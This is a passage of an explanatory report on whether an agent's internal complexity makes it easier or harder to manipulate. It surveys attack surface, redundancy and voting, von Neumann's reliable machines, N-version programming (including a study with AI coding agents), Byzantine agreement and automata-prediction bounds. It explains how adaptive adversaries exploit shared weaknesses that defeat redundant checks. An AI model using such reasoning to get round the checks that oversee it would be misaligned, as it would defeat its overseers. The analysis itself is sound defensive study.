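# Does internal complexity make an agent easier or harder to manipulate?

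## What complexity, manipulation and robustness mean here

An agent is anything that takes in information and acts on it to achieve some goal, such as a person, a company, a trading program or an AI system that books travel. Agents vary widely in internal complexity. A thermostat has a sensor and a switch, while a large company has thousands of people who brief, check and occasionally deceive one another. This report examines whether greater internal complexity makes an agent easier or harder for an outsider to manipulate. Researchers in computer security, game theory, psychology and AI have each encountered some version of this question, but no established theory covers all of it, and results from one field often apply to the others only by analogy.

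Internal complexity could plausibly make an agent easier or harder to manipulate. If a thermostat has one sensor, someone can turn the heating on by holding an ice pack against it. If a building has ten sensors and a caretaker who reads them, the ice pack produces one cold reading and nine warm ones, and the caretaker will probably go and look. But the caretaker also reads email, so someone can instead get the heating turned on by forging a message from the landlord.

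### Agents, components and adversaries

Internal complexity is how much interacting machinery an agent contains. A component is a part of the agent that takes inputs, produces outputs, and can fail or be influenced from outside separately from the rest. Manipulation is choosing an agent's inputs so that it acts for an outsider's ends rather than its own. An adversary is an outsider who attempts this, and an adaptive adversary studies the agent and its defences before choosing the input. An entry point is a component or channel that the adversary can affect. A captured component is one whose output serves the adversary, whether or not the agent as a whole has been manipulated.

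The definition of manipulation excludes honest influence and mere breakage. A tenant who truthfully reports that a flat is freezing influences the caretaker without manipulating him, because the caretaker wants to know. A vandal who smashes the thermostat disables it but does not make it serve his purposes. Much of the evidence on complex systems is about breakage, and it is relevant to manipulation only to the extent that breaking a part requires the same kind of access as taking control of it.

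Standard models of rational choice have little room for captured components. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) illustrates those models with Alexei, who plays a video game. He sees the game only through the screen, affects it only through the controller, and can treat himself as indivisible. An adversary could deceive him only by changing the picture. The paper contrasts him with Emmy, who lives inside the environment she is trying to influence. She is made of the same stuff as her surroundings, has no well-defined input and output channels, and has parts that others can modify and that can work against each other. People, firms and AI systems are all in Emmy's position, so any list of an agent's entry points depends on where someone has drawn the agent's boundary. The paper is an informal survey of open problems and contains no theorem about whether having parts helps or hurts.

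### Robustness to accident and robustness to a hostile chooser

Robustness is how well an agent keeps pursuing its own ends under faults or hostile inputs. Robustness to accidents and robustness to adversaries are separate properties. An agent is robust to accidents if its probability of failure, averaged over the faults and inputs that occur by chance, is low. It is robust to an adversary if no input the adversary can send, or none the adversary has the resources to find, makes the agent act for the adversary.

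Suppose one input in a million triggers a fault that an outsider could exploit. An engineer who tests the agent on a thousand random inputs has about a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding the fault, so they will probably call the agent reliable, even though an adversary who knows the input can trigger the fault on the first attempt.

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues) places robustness to random faults and resistance to manipulation in one scheme of faults, errors and failures. The shared vocabulary is convenient, but the two properties need different evidence. *Programming Satan's Computer* (Anderson and Needham) contrasts ordinary engineers, who have to cope with bad luck, with designers of security protocols, whose computer returns wrong answers at the most inconvenient possible moment. Schneier (2001), in the foreword to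 Ross Anderson's *Security Engineering*, draws the same line between random faults and an intelligent, malicious adversary who keeps trying.

A network experiment shows how much the two can differ. In *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks*, Albert, Jeong and Barabási generated two kinds of network, each with 10,000 nodes and 20,000 links. In one kind, nearly every node had about the same number of links, while in the other, called scale-free, most nodes had few links and a handful had very many. They then removed nodes and measured how this changed the network's diameter, the average length of the shortest path between two nodes.

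Removing 5% of the nodes at random left the diameter of the scale-free network unchanged, while removing the 5% with the most links doubled it. In the evenly wired network, the diameter rose steadily and by about the same amount either way. The scale-free pattern also held on a map of the Internet with 6,209 nodes, where removing 2.5% of the nodes at random had no effect and removing the 2.5% with the most links more than tripled the diameter.

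Since both artificial networks had the same number of nodes and links, the gap between the effects of accident and attack must come from how the links were distributed. Accidents mostly remove unimportant nodes because most nodes are unimportant, while an attacker targets the hubs. The evenly wired network had just as many links and still degraded under random loss, so redundant wiring did not by itself make it robust to accident. Albert and colleagues removed nodes rather than taking control of them, and a network has no goals of its own, so the result applies to agents only by analogy. I expect the analogy to hold best for agents in which a few components receive nearly all the information or make nearly all the decisions.

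### The arguments on each side

Four considerations suggest that complexity makes an agent easier to manipulate.

- Every component that receives something from outside is a possible entry point, and the adversary may need only the weakest.
- Components interact, and nobody tests all the interactions. Among n components there are n(n−1)/2 pairs, which is 36 pairs for nine components and 4,005 for ninety, before anyone counts interactions among three or more.
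- An adversary can turn a healthy part against the whole. In one protocol that Anderson and Needham analyse, an attacker keeps an old key alive by returning it again and again to the trusted server, which obligingly stamps it with the current time.
- An agent that understands more kinds of message is open to more kinds of deception. Nobody can blackmail a thermostat.

The considerations on the other side number five.

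- Redundant components can carry on the work when the adversary has captured some of them.
- Diverse components, with different designs or different sources of information, are less likely to fall for the same trick.
- One component can check another's output before the agent acts on it.
- Barriers between components can contain the damage from a capture. Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, described such a barrier in 1975: a "protected subsystem", whose data only its own procedures can touch and which other programs can call only at designated points.
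- An adversary has to predict how the agent will respond, and a complicated agent may cost more to predict.

A single feature often makes an agent both easier and harder to manipulate. A component that checks incoming messages for fraud has to read fraudulent messages, so it is also an entry point. A link that lets one part correct another also lets a captured part mislead the rest. Which effect is larger depends on how the parts combine, so we can't determine it by counting features.

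### Nine components, three outcomes

In this example, an agent has nine components, and a hostile message captures each of them with probability 0.05. The baseline is an agent with only one such component, so the message would capture the whole agent with probability 0.05.

Say first that one captured component is enough to control the agent, as in a firm where any of nine employees can wire money alone. If the captures are independent, the agent survives only when all nine components hold, and it falls with probability

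1 − 0.95⁹ ≈ 0.37.

That is more than seven times the baseline.

Now let the agent act only on what a majority of the nine components support, an arrangement that engineers have long used for machines with faulty parts. The adversary needs five captures. There are 126 ways to choose five components out of nine, so the probability of exactly five captures is

126 × 0.05⁵ × 0.95⁴ ≈ 0.000032.

The chance of six to nine captures adds about 0.000001 to the total. The agent is therefore captured in roughly one of every 30,000 attempts, about 1,500 times less often than the single component.

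Finally, the nine components could be copies of one program that all read the same message, so that the message captures either every copy or none. The probability is then 0.05 under either rule, so having nine copies instead of one adds no protection. When one cause makes several components fail, it is called common-mode failure.

The probability of capture ranged from 0.37 to 0.00003 with the same number of components. In real agents, components are somewhere between fully independent and identical, and even a small shared weakness can greatly raise the probability of capture under majority rule. If a tenth of each component's risk comes from a cause that captures all nine together, that cause alone creates a 0.005 probability of capture, about 150 times the majority-rule probability for fully independent components.

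An adaptive adversary will look for that cause. The figure of 0.05 applies to someone who sends a single message without testing it first. Someone who can rehearse on a copy of the agent will discard messages that capture two or three components and keep searching for one that captures five. Components that fail independently under random faults may therefore fail together under attack, so a good record against accidents is weak evidence of resistance to manipulation.

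How easily an agent can be manipulated also depends on what the adversary wants, since a rule that protects the agent from being forced to act can make it easier to block. If the agent acts only when all nine components agree, an adversary who wants it to act must capture all nine. With independent captures, the probability of that is about two in a trillion. An adversary who wants the agent to do nothing needs to capture only one, and the probability of that is again 0.37.

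### Complexity has several measures

Counting components is one of several ways to measure complexity. Game theorists count the states of an automaton, which are the distinct internal conditions a rule-following machine can be in. In some models of the mind, the measure is the number of subagents, which are components with their own goals or preferences. AI researchers count a model's parameters, which are the numbers that training adjusts, or the reasoning steps the model takes before it answers.

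These measures can change independently. Nine copies of a program have nine times as many parts as one copy, but take barely longer to describe. A language model that reasons for longer uses more computation but has the same number of parameters. Testing the claim that complex agents are harder to manipulate therefore requires specifying which measure increases and what stays fixed. A proof about automaton states does not necessarily apply to parameters.

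### Attack surface

In computer security, the attack surface is a measure of exposure that doesn't depend on size. An agent's attack surface is the set of all its entry points. In *Measuring Relative Attack Surfaces*, Howard, Pincus and Wing proposed comparing versions of a system by counting opportunities for attack. They argued that counting known bugs misses undiscovered ones and treats trivial bugs the same as disastrous ones. They distinguished the targets an adversary wants to control from enablers, the other processes and data the adversary uses along the way, such as a web browser that unpacks a malicious file. The measure's other components are the channels through which the adversary reaches these resources and the access rights attached to them.

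Howard and colleagues scored versions of the Windows operating system on 20 features, such as open network connections and enabled guest accounts. Windows Server 2003 in its default state did much better than its predecessors. Switching on Microsoft's web server worsened the score of Windows NT 4.0 dramatically but that of Windows Server 2003 only marginally, so the effect of adding a component depended on the rest of the system. The scores are relative, and the outside evidence that Howard and colleagues cited for them was anecdotal.

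Manadhata, Kaynar and Wing (2007), in *A Formal Model for A System’s Attack Surface*, wanted a measure of attack surface that did not depend on an expert's memory of past attacks. They modelled a system as an automaton with input, output and internal actions. A direct entry point is a method (a callable piece of the program) that receives data from the environment. An indirect entry point is an internal method that receives that data from another entry point, direct or indirect. For example, when a web server's login page passes a password to an authentication module, the module is an indirect entry point even though outsiders never contact it directly. The full attack surface also includes the methods that send data out, the communication channels, and stored data that the adversary can read or write.

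They proved that, against the same attacker, a system with a larger attack surface is open to more potential attacks. The measure is of exposure, not of how many flaws the system contains, so a widely exposed system can still be well written. A method that runs with full administrative rights adds more to the attack surface than one without them, because an attacker is more likely to use it.

An agent can therefore be complex inside and still have a small attack surface, because a component that outside data never reach adds nothing to the surface. Under the definition of indirect entry points, however, most of a densely connected agent may count towards the surface, since outside data may travel almost everywhere in it. MITRE's *CQE-9226*, an entry in a catalogue of software quality problems, places excessive attack surface under excessive code complexity, but the Windows comparison is a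 reason to treat the two separately.

A count of entry points also leaves out how the components combine. In the nine-component example, the probability of capture varies by a factor of about 11,000 depending on the combination rule, even though the same nine entry points are open in every case.

### Economy of mechanism

The best-known advice on complexity in computer security is to avoid it. The first of Saltzer and Schroeder's eight design principles for protection mechanisms, economy of mechanism, is to keep the design as simple and small as possible. They argue that normal use will not reveal a design mistake that opens an unwanted path to protected information, because ordinary users do not look for improper access. Someone has to find the mistake by inspecting the mechanism line by line, which is feasible only if the mechanism is small. *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder’s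 1975 Design Principles* states that a simpler design is easier to test and validate.

This argument is about what people can verify, so it applies most strongly to a mechanism that someone can read in full. It applies less to a brain or a large neural network, which nobody could check in full even at a tenth of its size.

The same list also recommends adding machinery. Under separation of privilege, a mechanism that needs two keys is better than one that needs only one, because no single accident, deception or breach of trust is then enough to open it. Saltzer and Schroeder give the examples of bank safe-deposit boxes and the two people who must both give the command to fire a nuclear weapon. As with any unanimity rule, either key-holder can block the action. Another principle, least privilege, gives every program only the rights its job requires, which limits the damage if one is captured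 and reduces the number of interactions an auditor has to examine. Taken together, the advice is to keep each protective part small and to divide authority among several of them.

A small system is not necessarily safe either. The protocols that Anderson and Needham collected exchange only about two to five messages, yet attackers or researchers broke them. One of Britain's largest banks wrote each customer's encrypted PIN on the card's magnetic strip so that cash machines could check it while the central computer was busy. Nothing tied the PIN to the account number, so a criminal with a card encoder was able to change the account number on his own card to someone else's, type his own PIN, and withdraw that person's money.

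Researchers also missed flaws when they read carefully. Denning and Sacco proposed a three-message protocol for sharing encryption keys in 1982. Its last message contained a key that the sender had signed, but the signed part did not name the intended recipient. The recipient could therefore re-encrypt it for a third party and pose as the sender. Abadi noticed the flaw in 1994, twelve years after the protocol was proposed.

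## A machine built from redundant unreliable parts

Under the principle of economy of mechanism, every added part is another place for a mistake. In five lectures in California in January 1952, the mathematician John von Neumann showed when adding parts helps instead. *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (von Neumann, 1952), the version of the lectures published in 1956, explains how to build a machine that is far more reliable than any of its parts. Complexity here means the number of parts, and von Neumann studied robustness to accidents.

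He called the parts organs and modelled them loosely on neurons. Each organ takes in on-or-off signals and outputs one a moment later, with a fixed probability that the output is wrong. These errors accumulate in a long computation. A signal that passes through 20 organs in a row, each of which flips it with probability 0.05, arrives wrong about 44% of the time, so the machine has to correct errors as it goes.

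### The majority organ

Suppose three lines should all carry the same signal, and each is wrong with probability h, independently of the others. A majority organ reads the three lines and gives out whatever at least two of them carry. The probability that at least two are wrong is

3h²(1 − h) + h³ = 3h² − 2h³.

The organ itself errs with probability e, in which case it gives out the opposite of the majority. Its output is therefore wrong if most of its inputs are wrong and it works properly, or if most of its inputs are right and it errs. Adding the two probabilities gives

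h′ = (1 − e)(3h² − 2h³) + e(1 − 3h² + 2h³) = e + (1 − 2e)(3h² − 2h³).

A perfect majority organ would cut an error probability of 0.1 to 0.028. An imperfect one adds errors of its own, so voting again on the results may not help. To vote again, the designer feeds three outputs from separate organs and separate lines into another majority organ, and can repeat this for any number of rounds.

The outcome is easier to see if we measure how much better the signal is than a coin toss. Writing h = ½ − d turns the formula into

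d′ = (1 − 2e)(3d/2 − 2d³).

When d is small the cubed term hardly matters, and each round multiplies d by about 1.5(1 − 2e). This multiplier is greater than 1 only if e is below 1/6. If e is 1/6 or more, every round shrinks d whatever its starting value, and the signal decays into a coin toss. If e is below 1/6 and the signal starts out better than a coin toss, the error probability settles at

h₀ = ½(1 − √((1 − 6e)/(1 − 2e))),

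which is roughly e + 3e² for small e. The table follows a signal that starts with an error probability of 0.2, once with organs well below the threshold and once with organs slightly above it.

| Rounds of voting | Error probability, e = 0.05 | Error probability, e = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| 1 | 0.144 | 0.262 |
| 2 | 0.100 | 0.302 |
| 3 | 0.075 | 0.331 |
| 5 | 0.061 | 0.372 |
| 10 | 0.059 | 0.430 |
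| 20 | 0.059 | 0.476 |

Twenty rounds of voting use about 3.5 billion original lines. With the worse organs, the resulting signal is much less reliable than any one of those lines.

The 1/6 limit applies to the most favourable case, in which all three inputs should agree. An organ that computes combines signals that can legitimately differ, so the errors on its inputs can add up instead of cancelling. Von Neumann's rigorous construction, which takes a majority vote on each signal before computing with it, works only if e is below 0.0073. It also roughly triples the number of organs for every step in the computation. A calculation 160 steps deep would need about 2 × 10⁷⁶ times as many organs, a factor he estimated to be somewhat larger than the number of electrons in the universe.

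### Bundles instead of single lines

Voting of this kind cannot reduce the error rate below e, because the last organ errs at that rate even when its inputs are correct. Von Neumann removed this limit by carrying each signal on a bundle of N lines, a technique he called multiplexing. In the version he calculated, a bundle means "yes" if at least 93% of its lines are on and "no" if at most 7% are on, and anything in between counts as a malfunction. A single organ can no longer spoil a signal, because a malfunction requires many lines to fail together.

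A multiplexed machine alternates between computing and cleaning up. In the computing stage, one organ works on the first line of each input bundle, another on the second line of each, and so on. This stage can produce a bundle with more errors than any of its inputs. Suppose the organs take a majority of three bundles with five lines each. Two bundles have four lines on, and the third has none. If the off line is in a different position in each of the first two bundles, the output has only three lines on.

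In the cleaning stage, the machine shuffles the lines of a bundle and takes majority votes among groups of three. If 21% of the lines start out wrong, about 12% are wrong after one round of error-free voting. The shuffle matters because lines that branch off from the same organ are wrong at the same time, so a vote among them can't correct the error.

Von Neumann did the full calculation for a two-input organ that switches off only when both inputs are on. This design requires e to be below 0.0107, and he used e = 0.005. The table gives his figures for the probability that one multiplexed operation malfunctions, beside a later editor's recalculation from his formula.

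| Lines in a bundle | Von Neumann's figure | Recalculated figure |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.7 × 10⁻² | 3.0 × 10⁻² |
| 2,000 | 2.6 × 10⁻³ | 3.1 × 10⁻³ |
| 3,000 | 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.7 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 5,000 | 4.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 6.1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 10,000 | 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 2.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 20,000 | 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 9.2 × 10⁻¹⁹ |
| 25,000 | 1.2 × 10⁻²³ | 5.5 × 10⁻²³ |

A bundle of 1,000 lines is less reliable than a single organ, which fails with probability 0.005, but beyond that size reliability improves extremely fast. Von Neumann considered a computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes, each acting every five microseconds, and asked for eight hours between errors. That is about 1.4 × 10¹³ operations, and by his figures this reliability requires bundles of 14,000 lines. Making the bundles 25% larger would make the machine 1,600 times more reliable. He thought such numbers impractical for the hardware of 1952 but not out of the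 question for a brain.

The calculation depends on organs that err independently and at a constant rate. Von Neumann called the constant rate unrealistic, since a real organ's error rate may vary with its inputs, its history and its surroundings. The neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch recalled in *The Stability of Biological Systems* that von Neumann also used to ask how he could drink three glasses of whiskey, enough to shift the thresholds of his neurons, and still think, speak and walk. Whiskey reaches all the neurons at once, so the errors it causes are not independent, and a larger bundle of neurons would not correct them. McCulloch added in *Reliable Systems Using Unreliable Units* that von Neumann was unhappy with his result because it required better neurons than he could expect in real brains.

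### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Vacuum tubes wear out at different times, so it is reasonable to assume at first that hardware failures are independent. Software fails because of design mistakes rather than wear, and a second copy contains the same mistakes. Engineers therefore proposed N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately, the machine runs all the versions, and a voter takes the majority answer. They hoped that the teams would make different mistakes.

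In 1986 Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* tested that hope statistically. Nine students at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program from the same specification. The program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile, and it produced 241 yes-or-no results along the way. The students could consult any books but could not discuss the project with each other. To enter the experiment, each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs and compared their results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program. Any difference in the 241 results counted as a failure.

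Individually, the programs were very good. Six never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1% of the inputs. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, two or more would have failed together on about 126 inputs. They did so on 1,255, and on two of those inputs eight programs failed at once. The test statistic was 100.51, and anything above 2.33 was enough to reject independence at the 99% level.

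Versions written at different universities still failed on the same inputs. One Virginia version failed on 323 inputs, and one Irvine version failed on all of them, whereas independence predicts 0.3 shared failures. Knight and Leveson traced the cause in several cases. A program can check whether three points lie on a line by computing the angle they form, which should be either 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one student forgot the 180-degree case. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in exact arithmetic but occasionally wrong when a computer rounds. The versions shared no code, but they had common-mode failures because the same parts of the problem were hard for everyone.

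The result started a long dispute with Algirdas Avižienis, who had helped to invent N-version programming, and several of his former students. They called the programming process casual, the testing inadequate and the problem too small to allow much diversity. They also pointed to their own experiment at UCLA, where identical faults were rare. About five years after the first publication, Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that the UCLA group had counted identical faults but never tested whether failures coincided. Two different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. They also noted that the UCLA specification was 64 pages long partly because it prescribed the algorithms, which leaves less room for diversity.

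Knight and Leveson had the stronger case on the narrow point of independence. Their critics offered no test that contradicted them, and Knight and Leveson wrote in their reply that a NASA study of 20 programs from four universities, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, had reached the same conclusion. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) modelled the shared failures and concluded that minor changes in the development environment would do little to reduce them. Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence at the extreme reliability the most critical systems need.

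Voting still helped a good deal. Knight and Leveson reported that a single version failed with average probability 0.0007 and a vote among three versions with probability 0.00004, about 17 times less often. If the versions had failed independently, the probability for three would have been about 0.000001, so an engineer who assumed independence would have underestimated the failure rate by a factor of roughly 40.

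In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems as the programmers. They combined five coding tools, 23 underlying models and three programming languages to produce 69 programs, 48 of which passed the 200 acceptance tests. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million random inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs had failed independently. Of the 158 pairs of failing programs that came from different tools, 87 failed on exactly the same inputs. The usual mistake was again geometric. Many programs drew a circle through three points when the task called for the smallest circle that contains them.

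Ron and colleagues then tested every possible group of three of the 48 programs, with each group voting on the output. The mean number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group, which they took as strong evidence that the method is useful. But an adversary who can search for a bad input needs only one, so the relevant figure is the share of systems with at least one failing input. That share fell much less, from 44% of single programs to 32% of groups. Voting mostly removed failures unique to one program and left the shared ones in place, and the worst groups still failed on 419 inputs. A failure here is any wrong output, including one that wouldn't help an adversary, so these shares are a rough upper guide to how many systems an adversary could exploit with the inputs tested.

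### Components that lie

A faulty component in these experiments sends the same wrong answer to every recipient. A captured component can do more damage by sending conflicting messages to different parts of the agent. In *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults*, Pease, Shostak and Lamport proved that no ordinary three-processor design can tolerate one faulty processor if it sends inconsistent messages. Before 1980, engineers had generally assumed that three processors were enough.

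In 1982 the same researchers, Lamport, Shostak and Pease, recast the problem as a story about an army in *The Byzantine Generals Problem*. A commander sends an order to his lieutenants, and he or any of them may be a traitor. The loyal lieutenants must all obey the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the order he sent. The generals communicate through reliable messengers, but a traitor may say anything to anyone.

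With three generals and one traitor this is impossible. Suppose the commander is loyal and orders both lieutenants to attack, but the second lieutenant is a traitor and tells the first, "He told me to retreat." The first lieutenant has to attack, because his commander is loyal. Now suppose the commander is the traitor. He tells the first lieutenant to attack and the second to retreat, and the second honestly reports what he heard. The first lieutenant has received the same messages as in the first case, so he has to attack again. By the same reasoning, the second lieutenant has to retreat, because that is the order he heard from the commander. The two loyal lieutenants now do different things, which breaks the rule that they obey the same order. Lamport and colleagues warned readers to distrust such informal arguments and cited the 1980 paper for the rigorous proof.

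A solution exists with four generals. Each of the three lieutenants tells the other two what he heard from the commander, and each then follows the majority of the three reports he holds. If one lieutenant lies, each of the other two still has two honest reports, which form a majority. If the commander lies, all three lieutenants are loyal and hold the same three reports, so they reach the same decision.

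Tolerating f traitors takes at least 3f + 1 generals. If 3f generals were enough, three generals could each simulate f of them and together tolerate one traitor, which is impossible. Agreement also takes many messages. The method for four generals uses 9, and its extension to seven generals and two traitors uses 156.

The bound is stricter than the one for a simple vote. Nine components can withstand four captures if an honest outsider counts the votes, as in the earlier example, but only two if they have to reach agreement among themselves. Unforgeable signatures close most of this gap, because a lieutenant who receives both "attack" and "retreat" signed by the commander knows the commander is the traitor. According to Lamport's note on the 1980 paper, 2f + 1 processors are enough if they use digital signatures.

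The proof puts no limits on what the traitors do. They may coordinate, know the whole method and act at the worst possible moment, so the proof covers malice as well as accident, although Lamport and colleagues wrote mainly about malfunctioning computers. It guarantees that the loyal generals will agree, but not that their decision will be good. The researchers noted that a few traitors can still swing a majority vote when the loyal generals are almost evenly split, but that neither choice could then be called bad. That influence might still be enough for an adversary with a stake in the outcome.

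### One message to every copy

Redundancy helps most against an adversary who has to capture components one at a time, for example by bribing officials or breaking into separately run computers. To defeat a group of 31 components that agree by the Byzantine method, such an adversary must capture 11, and the work on the first ten is wasted if the adversary can't capture an eleventh. But if a single component counts the votes or carries out the decision, the adversary can capture just that one instead, much as the last organ in von Neumann's single-line machine set a minimum error rate for the whole machine.

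An adversary who can send one message to every copy can capture them all at once if they share a weakness, and larger bundles don't prevent this. Going from 10,000 lines to 20,000 reduces the probability of failure from independent faults from about 10⁻¹⁰ to about 10⁻¹⁹, but doesn't change the probability of failure from the shared weakness.

A Byzantine agreement method doesn't stop such a message, and may even help deliver it. Lamport and colleagues noted that the method guarantees only that all the working processors use the same input, even if that input is meaningless. If an outsider gets a hostile message accepted as the input, every working processor will process it. They recommended separate input devices for important data, such as several radars, so that a single false reading would not determine the result. This helps only if the adversary cannot fool all the radars in the same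 way.

Using copies with different designs gives some protection against a shared message, because the message works only if it exploits a weakness that most of them have in common. At the average failure rates in the 1986 experiment, someone trying random inputs would make a single version fail about once in 1,400 attempts and a three-version vote fail about once in 25,000. Diversity made a blind search about 17 times longer, which matters if each attempt risks exposure but hardly matters to someone who can rehearse on private copies. An adaptive adversary also would not search blindly. Anyone who has taught geometry could guess that some of the programs would go wrong on three points in a line, and would try such inputs first.

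## How large a predictor must be to exploit an agent

An adversary who can predict what an agent will do doesn't need to search blindly for its weaknesses. Game theorists have worked out how much the resources needed to predict an agent increase with its complexity when the agent is a finite automaton, a rule-following machine with a limited number of states. In this section, complexity means the number of states.

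The simplest setting is matching pennies, a zero-sum game. In each round the agent and its adversary, the predictor, choose heads or tails without seeing each other's choice. If the choices match, the agent pays the predictor 1, and if they differ, the predictor pays the agent 1. An agent that flips a fair coin every round breaks even on average whatever the predictor does. Neither side can guarantee itself more than that, so the value of the game is 0. The agent does worst when the predictor always knows its next move, losing 1 per round.

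The predictor exploits the agent if it holds the agent's long-run average payoff below the value of the game. This is not quite manipulation, because a predictor can win every round against an agent that ignores it. But an adversary usually has to predict an agent's responses to steer it, so the resources needed for prediction matter for manipulation too.

### Automata that play matching pennies

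An automaton begins in a start state. Its rules specify the move it plays in each state and the state it enters next, depending on the opponent's move. For instance, a two-state automaton can play heads until its opponent plays tails, and then play tails forever. The agent may draw its automaton at random before the first round, but after that the rules and the opponent's moves determine everything it does. When two automata play each other, they eventually return to a pair of states they have been in before and then repeat the same loop, so the long-run average is well defined.

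Ben-Porath (1991), in *Repeated Games with Finite Automata*, asked how much larger than the agent's automaton the predictor's must be for the predictor to gain anything. If the predictor's designer knows which automaton the agent uses, an automaton of the same size is enough. The designer gives the predictor one state for each of the agent's n states. In each state, the predictor plays the move the agent is about to play, then enters the state that corresponds to the agent's next one. It therefore wins every round and holds the agent to −1.

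### Working through every possible automaton

Now suppose the designer knows only that the agent has n states. There are 2ⁿ ways to assign heads or tails to the states, n²ⁿ ways to fill in the next states (each state needs one for each of the opponent's two moves), and n possible start states. That makes

N = n²ⁿ⁺¹ × 2ⁿ

automata, which is 128 for n = 2 and about 2 × 10⁵⁹ for n = 20.

Ben-Porath's predictor works through the list, starting by shadowing the first automaton. If the agent is using that automaton, the predictor wins every round. If the agent is using a different one, the predictor may still win every round, but if the agent ever plays a move that the shadow does not match, the lost round rules out the first automaton. The predictor then switches to shadowing another automaton on the list that would have produced exactly the moves seen so far. Because nothing is random once play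 has started, the designer can calculate in advance which state that automaton would be in at that moment and start the shadow there.

Each further loss rules out at least one more automaton, so the predictor loses fewer than N rounds. Finitely many losses don't change a long-run average, so the agent averages −1. The predictor needs at most N shadows of n states each, or n²ⁿ⁺² × 2ⁿ states, which grows like exp(c n ln n) for a constant c. In other zero-sum games, the same method limits the agent to the payoff it could guarantee if the opponent saw each of its moves before replying.

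### A random list of moves on repeat

Ben-Porath's other theorem gives a condition under which, in the limit, the predictor gains nothing from its extra size. If the agent has n states, the predictor has Q(n) states, and ln Q(n)/n tends to 0 as n grows, then the value of the game between the two automata also tends to 0. Every polynomial Q(n) meets this condition, even n¹⁰⁰.

To achieve this, the agent flips a coin n times before the game, writes down the results, and then plays that list over and over, ignoring the predictor. An automaton with n states can carry out this strategy.

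During the first pass through the list, every move is a fresh coin flip, so no predictor can expect to do better than break even. On later passes the predictor may have learned something, but it can carry over only what its state records, and it has just Q(n) states. Take any one of those states as the starting point of a pass. From there, the predictor's moves depend only on the flips it sees during the pass, so for that starting point the flips are still as good as fresh. The probability that it beats the list by more than ε per round is at most exp(−ε²n/2). With Q(n) possible starting points, the probability that any of them does so is at most

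Q(n) × exp(−ε²n/2),

which tends to 0 if Q(n) grows more slowly than every exponential.

For example, if the list has 10,000 moves and the predictor has a trillion states, the probability that the predictor can ever win more than 0.1 per round over a pass is below one in five billion.

Ben-Porath extended the theorem to other measures of complexity, as long as they don't differ too much from the number of states. He also distinguished the complexity of a strategy from the complexity of choosing it. The theorems assume that players can consider every automaton up to their size limit, so a large enough predictor may exist even if no one can design it.

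### Two to the power n

Ben-Porath's results leave a wide gap between subexponential sizes, which are too small, and exp(c n ln n), which is enough. Makarov (2020), in *Playing odds and evens with finite automata*, closed most of it for matching pennies, also called odds and evens. The smallest fixed predictor that wins all but finitely many rounds against every n-state agent has 2ⁿ states, up to a factor polynomial in n.

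A predictor needs over a million states to keep winning against every agent with 20 states. Some of these agents have their states in a ring and move one place round it whenever they lose. While such an agent keeps losing, it repeats a fixed pattern of 20 moves. To keep winning, the predictor must end up in a loop that plays the same pattern. Loops for different patterns cannot share a state, because each state leads to exactly one next state while the predictor is winning. There are 52,377 patterns of 20 moves, leaving out those that repeat a shorter pattern and counting rotations of a pattern only once. Each needs a loop of at least 20 states, so the predictor needs at least 1,047,540.

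Makarov's predictor needs fewer states because it ignores most of the agent's automaton. As long as the predictor keeps winning, only the pattern the agent plays while losing matters. Agents with 20 states can produce at most about 84 million such patterns, whereas there are 10⁵⁹ automata of that size. The predictor contains many copies of each pattern, arranged in one large ring, and moves on to the next copy whenever it loses. Makarov showed that if the copies are ordered randomly, the probability that some agent escapes every copy is less than 1. At least one order therefore beats every agent, although the proof doesn't identify it.

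The table compares the minimum with the two constructions, using the formulas in Makarov's proofs.

| Agent's states | Minimum for any predictor | Makarov's construction | Ben-Porath's construction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 990 | 7.5 × 10⁸ | 1.0 × 10²⁵ |
| 20 | 1,047,540 | 1.7 × 10¹³ | 4.6 × 10⁶⁰ |
| 40 | 1.1 × 10¹² | 3.5 × 10²⁰ | 2.6 × 10¹⁴³ |

A predictor thus needs at least a million states to exploit an agent with 20 states, and at least a trillion to exploit one with 40. This protection looks very strong partly because size is counted in states rather than bits of memory. A memory of b bits can be in 2ᵇ different states, so a trillion states take only 40 bits, or five bytes. Even Makarov's construction for a 40-state agent needs less than nine bytes.

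The agent's size and the predictor's size are counted differently. Most of the agent's complexity is a fixed table of moves written by its designer, and the agent needs very little memory to keep its place in the table. The predictor has to learn the table by watching, which takes roughly one bit of memory per entry. The memory needed for prediction, measured in bits, therefore grows in proportion to the agent's size rather than exponentially. To make the predictor use a gigabyte of memory, the agent needs a table of about eight billion moves. If the agent simply repeats its list of moves, a short program that records the list and plays it back will beat it.

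### Predictors just below the threshold

A predictor can exploit an agent without being certain of winning. Neyman had already shown in *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata* (1997) that slightly more than 2ⁿ states are enough to push the agent's average payoff close to −1 if the predictor, too, can draw its automaton at random.

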